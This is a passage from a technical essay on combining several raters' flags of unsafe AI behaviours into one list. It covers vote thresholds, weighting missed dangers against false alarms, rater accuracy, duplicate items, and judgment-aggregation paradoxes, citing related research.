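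The formula can also be used to work out the weighting that a threshold implies. A team that lists every behaviour flagged by at least two of five raters implicitly treats an omission as between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as an unwanted listing.

These penalties are for disagreeing with raters, not for being wrong about the behaviour. That makes sense if a flag expresses what a rater wants from an AI system, because leaving the behaviour off the combined list then overrides her objection. If flags are instead fallible evidence of whether a behaviour is unsafe, the team also needs to know how accurate the raters are and how common unsafe behaviours are.

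### Mistakes about the item

If an item is unsafe with probability P, leaving it off has an expected cost of bP, where b is now the cost of missing a real danger. Listing it has an expected cost of a(1 − P), where a is the cost of a false alarm. The team should list it when

P/(1 − P) > a/b

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) derives the same condition for deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a scientific claim.

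Suppose that five raters are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and 5% of items are unsafe, so the odds that an item is unsafe start at 1 to 19. Each rater who flags the item multiplies those odds by nine, and each rater who doesn't divides them by nine. If three of the five flag it, the odds are 9 to 19, so the item is still more likely to be safe. If four flag it, the odds are 729 to 19, and it is more likely to be unsafe. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to mark the item unsafe whenever the odds exceed 1 to 20, so three flags are enough.

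The table gives the same calculation for every possible count, and for raters who are right 60% of the time:

| Flags out of five | Probability unsafe, 90% accuracy | List if a miss costs more than this many false alarms | Probability unsafe, 60% accuracy | List if a miss costs more than this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 29% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.03 | 15% | 5.6 |
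| 3 | 32% | 2.1 | 7% | 12.7 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 171 | 3% | 28.5 |
| 1 | 0.007% | 13,851 | 1.5% | 64 |

With accurate raters, the team doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, because three flags is the right threshold for any ratio between 2.1 and 171. With weak raters, the right threshold depends heavily on the ratio. It is four flags at a ratio of 10, three at 20, two at 30 and one at 70.

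The two ways of weighing missed dangers against false alarms can give very different results. If a missed danger counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the formula for disagreements with raters gives a threshold of 1/21, so a single flag puts an item on the list. If the raters are 90% accurate, there are nearly 14,000 safe items with exactly one flag for every unsafe item with exactly one. A team that lists all of these items is ignoring the four accurate raters who did not flag each one, more than it is being cautious.

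*Knowing When Not to Answer* recommends a rule that looks similar, which is to reject a scientific claim if any one of its conditions is contradicted. That suits a claim whose conditions must all hold. Five raters answering the same question are a different case, because when one disagrees with the other four, their answers are evidence against that rater's answer.

*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) works out when a majority vote gives the most likely label. If an odd number of raters all have the same accuracy p on safe and unsafe items, the share of unsafe items must be between 1 − p and p. For 90% accuracy this range is 10% to 90%, and for 60% accuracy it is 40% to 60%, however many raters there are. A share of 5% is outside both ranges. The ranges shift if a missed danger and a false alarm are weighted differently. Weighting a missed danger 20 times as heavily almost exactly cancels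 the prior odds of 1 to 19 that an item is unsafe, which is why three flags is the right threshold at both accuracies.

The share of unsafe items has to come from the material the team is labelling, so a threshold chosen for a set of suspicious cases may be wrong for ordinary use of the same AI system.

### Raters who already allow for the costs

Raters may flag behaviours on weaker evidence if they know that a miss would be serious. If the team also lowers its own threshold, it counts the seriousness of a miss twice. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that the correct adjustment can be to raise the threshold instead.

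They argue that as a group grows, the share of raters who flag an unsafe item approaches their hit rate, and the share who flag a safe item approaches their false-flag rate. A threshold can separate unsafe items from safe ones only if it lies between these rates. Half is a good threshold if the hit rate is above 50% and the false-flag rate is below it, but raters who adjust for how bad each kind of error is may have both rates above 50% or both below it.

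In Marshall and colleagues' model, each rater receives a noisy signal that averages 1 for unsafe items and 0 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and flags the item if the signal exceeds her cut-off. If safe and unsafe items are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, her best cut-off is 0.5, which gives a hit rate of 69% and a false-flag rate of 31%. If a miss is three times as bad as a false flag, her best cut-off falls to about −0.6, and the rates rise to 94.5% and 72.5%. A majority vote in a large panel would then flag almost everything. The panel's threshold should be between 72.5% and 94.5%, far above the 25% that the first cost formula gives.

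One of their simulations has the reverse problem. False alarms count ten times as much as misses, and individuals are so reluctant to raise one that they rarely react even to real danger. As the group grows, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches only 30%, while a threshold of 3.5% brings it close to 100%. A team can avoid guessing at its raters' standards by asking them to apply a fixed definition of "unsafe" and weighing misses against false alarms only when it sets the threshold. It should still measure the raters' hit and false-flag rates on reference items, since they may not follow the instruction.

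Mammography gives an idea of how much a threshold can achieve in practice. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined the judgements of 101 radiologists on 182 mammograms whose true status was known. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. The researchers chose thresholds for groups of five on half of the mammograms and tested them on the other half. One threshold raised the hit rate to 86.1%, with false alarms close to a single radiologist's rate. Another cut false alarms to 22.6%, with about the same hit rate as a single radiologist.

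Both are improvements, but five radiologists with these average rates would have done better if their errors had been independent. A simple majority vote would then have had both a hit rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 21%. The shortfall suggests that the actual radiologists often made mistakes on the same mammograms.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested voting thresholds on AI judges. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and choose thresholds, and the other half to test those thresholds. They did this for several relative weightings of misses and false alarms. On their scale, the average loss was 60.25 with majority votes, 52.50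 with thresholds that took account of the weighting but assumed independent errors, and 50.77 with thresholds that also took account of shared errors.

About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from allowing for how much each kind of error matters. This is encouraging for a team with some reference items but too few to measure correlations. However, none of the four tasks was about unsafe behaviour, and the test items came from the same benchmarks as the items used for the estimates. Li and Hai also point out that shared errors can make unanimity misleading. If judges' votes are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a case is good.

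### Severe behaviours

A leaked password may be a much more serious problem than swearing, so a team may want to give it a higher severity weight. The obvious method, multiplying every disagreement about item j by a weight w, leaves the list at {1,2} however severe the leak is. Listing the item adds w(n − f) to the total distance and leaving it off adds wf, so w cancels when the two are compared.

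With a fixed list size, such weights can even push an important behaviour off the list. Suppose the team can run three tests and gives the drug dose a weight of 10. Without weights, the drug dose, the hidden failed test and the slur tie for third place. With the weight, including the drug dose adds 30 to the total distance, because three raters did not flag it, and leaving it out adds 20. Including it therefore raises the total by a net 10, while including either of the other two raises it by only 1, so one of them takes third place instead.

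The team probably wants a higher cost for missing a severe behaviour, with the cost of a false alarm unchanged. In the formula for disagreements with raters, b then differs from item to item. If leaving the password item off the list costs five times as much as an unwanted listing, its threshold is 1/6, and R5's flag alone is enough to include it. The other thresholds stay at one half, so the list is {1,2,8}.

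This helps the specialist without giving R5 extra weight, but it would equally help a rater who flagged the password by mistake. If we treat flags as evidence and all five raters are 80% accurate, one flag out of five is worth acting on only when a miss is more than 64 times as bad as a false alarm, even if half of all items are unsafe.

### Duplicate items

Lists of behaviours often contain near-duplicates, especially when several people contribute. Suppose the form also includes "removes documents without asking", and the four raters who flagged item 1 flag this too. The majority list gains one entry, but every other decision stays the same. Lackner and Maly call this property resistance to clones and show that every threshold rule has it.

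Adding a duplicate item can change a list of fixed size. If the team has room for two behaviours, the new item takes second place and lying about deleted files drops out. Duplication can also help an item under other rules. Lackner and Maly discuss a rule that adds the most-approved candidates until they hold more than half of all approvals. With scores of 3, 2 and 0, only the top candidate gets in. If the second candidate has a clone, both of them get in too.

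Duplicating a behaviour can change the minimax sets even if that behaviour isn't on the list. In the running example, the smallest possible maximum distance was 4, and {1,2} was not a minimax set because it is at distance 5 from R4. Now suppose the form contains the password item twice, and R5 flags both copies. R4 and R5 then disagree about nine items instead of eight, so every list must be at distance 5 or more from one of them. {1,2} is now a minimax set, and breaking ties by total distance selects it. Before the duplication, the same tie-break selected lists that also had a third behaviour, unrelated to passwords.

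The second password item also changes the proximity weights. It raises R5's average distance from the other raters from 4.75 to 5.75, and R4's from 5.25 to 5.5. R5 is now the farthest from the group, although nobody has expressed a new opinion.

The simplest remedy is to merge duplicates before counting. If the team isn't sure that two items mean the same thing, it can keep both and count each as half an item in the distances. If each rater gives both items the same answer, the distances between raters are the same as if the form had contained only one of the items. When lists have a fixed size, the team still needs to merge duplicates, because a half-weighted item takes up a whole place on the list.

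### Linked judgements

Items can also be linked by logic. Suppose a form asks whether three statements are true:

- A: acting without permission is unsafe.
- B: this case is an example of acting without permission.
- C: this case is unsafe.

The team considers C true exactly when A and B both are. Three raters answer as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
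| Rater 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts A and B and rejects C. This is the same problem as in the contract case, with a policy in place of the contract and an incident in place of the breach. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) illustrates it with the same three rows of ones and zeros.

Some links don't cause this problem. De Haan (2018), in *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation*, considers rules that each involve only two items, such as "if deleting one file is unsafe, deleting all of them is too". If the number of raters is odd and every rater follows such a rule, the majority verdicts follow it too. To break this rule, one majority would have to call the single deletion unsafe and another call the mass deletion safe. Any two majorities share at least one rater, and that rater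 would have broken the rule herself. A team should therefore check that each rater is consistent, particularly when using AI raters.

For the three statements above, the team can consider only consistent lists and take the one with the smallest total Hamming distance. Of the four consistent lists, (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) tie with a total of 4, while (0,0,0) has a total of 5. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) explains that this rule is equivalent to choosing the consistent list that agrees with the most individual answers from the raters.

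### Counting one disagreement twice

Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, object that Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. Raters 1 and 2 differ about B, and because both accept A, they must also differ about C. The Hamming distance between them is therefore 2, although they have only one difference of opinion.

Their alternative is based on compromises. A consistent list is a compromise between two others if it differs from both and agrees with at least one of them on every item. If two different lists have no compromise between them, the distance between them is 1. For lists further apart, the distance is the smallest number of steps of length 1 needed to get from one to the other. Duddy and Piggins prove that only this distance satisfies their five conditions. Three of these apply to any distance, another requires it to respect compromises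 to some extent, and the last sets it at 1 when no compromise exists.

No consistent list lies between the lists of raters 1 and 2, so the distance between them is 1. The lists of raters 2 and 3 are at distance 2, because these raters disagree about both A and B. The totals are now 2 for (1,1,1), 3 for (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and 4 for (0,0,0). Since (1,1,1) alone has the lowest total, there is no longer a tie, and the case is unsafe.

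The two distances can also select different winners, as in Duddy and Piggins's example with seven people:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two raters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hamming distance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Duddy and Piggins's distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Hamming distance, the group rejects A although four of the seven accept it, while under the alternative it accepts C even though five of the seven reject it. Neither result can match the majority on all three statements. Someone who cares mainly about the verdict on the case could reasonably prefer the Hamming result because it overrides the smaller majority.

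For these three statements, the new distance is the same as the Hamming distance on A and B alone, so the team could get the same result more simply by leaving C off the form. This isn't true for every link between the statements. If the third statement is "A and B have the same answer", any two different consistent lists are at distance 1, so the method picks the most common list.

### Policy, fact and verdict

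Whether to vote on the parts or on the verdict also depends on how heavily false alarms are weighted against misses. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, assume that every rater has the same probability, above one half, of being right about A and about B, and that all these judgements are independent. They prove that when false alarms and misses have equal weight, deciding A and B separately is the best of the three rules they compare. With unequal weights, any of the three can be best, including a direct majority vote on C.

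Suppose three raters each judge A correctly 80% of the time, and B likewise. When a case is unsafe, separate votes on A and B identify it 80% of the time, and a direct vote on C does so 70% of the time. When a case is safe because only one of A and B is true, separate votes produce a false alarm 9.3% of the time and a direct vote 6.9% of the time. Separate votes therefore catch about ten more cases per hundred unsafe ones, but raise about two and a half more false alarms per hundred of these safe cases. If the two kinds of case are equally common, a direct vote is better only when a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss.

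Larger panels can make the direct vote worse. A rater with 70% accuracy on each part accepts both parts of a truly unsafe case only 49% of the time. Alabert and Farré cite a result by the philosopher Christian List that implies a threshold at about 71%, the square root of one half. Below it, a large enough panel will almost certainly get A and B right and still vote that the unsafe case is safe.

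If the raters' disagreements are errors, this is a good reason to ask about the parts. But A is a policy question, on which they may want different things, and B is closer to a question of fact. Separate answers at least show which question they disagree about. Rater 2 might change her mind after seeing the log of what the AI system did, while rater 3 already agrees about what happened and objects to the policy.

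### The cost of computing a consistent list

When items are logically linked, the team can no longer decide each one separately. Endriss and colleagues show that finding a consistent list with the smallest total Hamming distance is intractable in general, whereas threshold rules and voting on the parts are still easy to compute. De Haan shows that the problem stays hard even if every link has the form "if these items are unsafe, so is that one".

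Duddy and Piggins's distance requires extra work, because the team has to find the shortest path between lists as well as the best list. If raters can answer 20 items freely and the answers to the other items follow from those, there are more than a million consistent lists.

A safety form is unlikely to be that tangled. If its links connect items only within small groups, both distances add up across the groups, and the team can solve each group separately. For a form with 100 cases like the one above, each with its own A, B and C, the team makes 100 comparisons of four lists. If all 100 cases share the same policy question A, they are no longer separate, but the team can solve the form once with A accepted and once with A rejected, and keep the better result.
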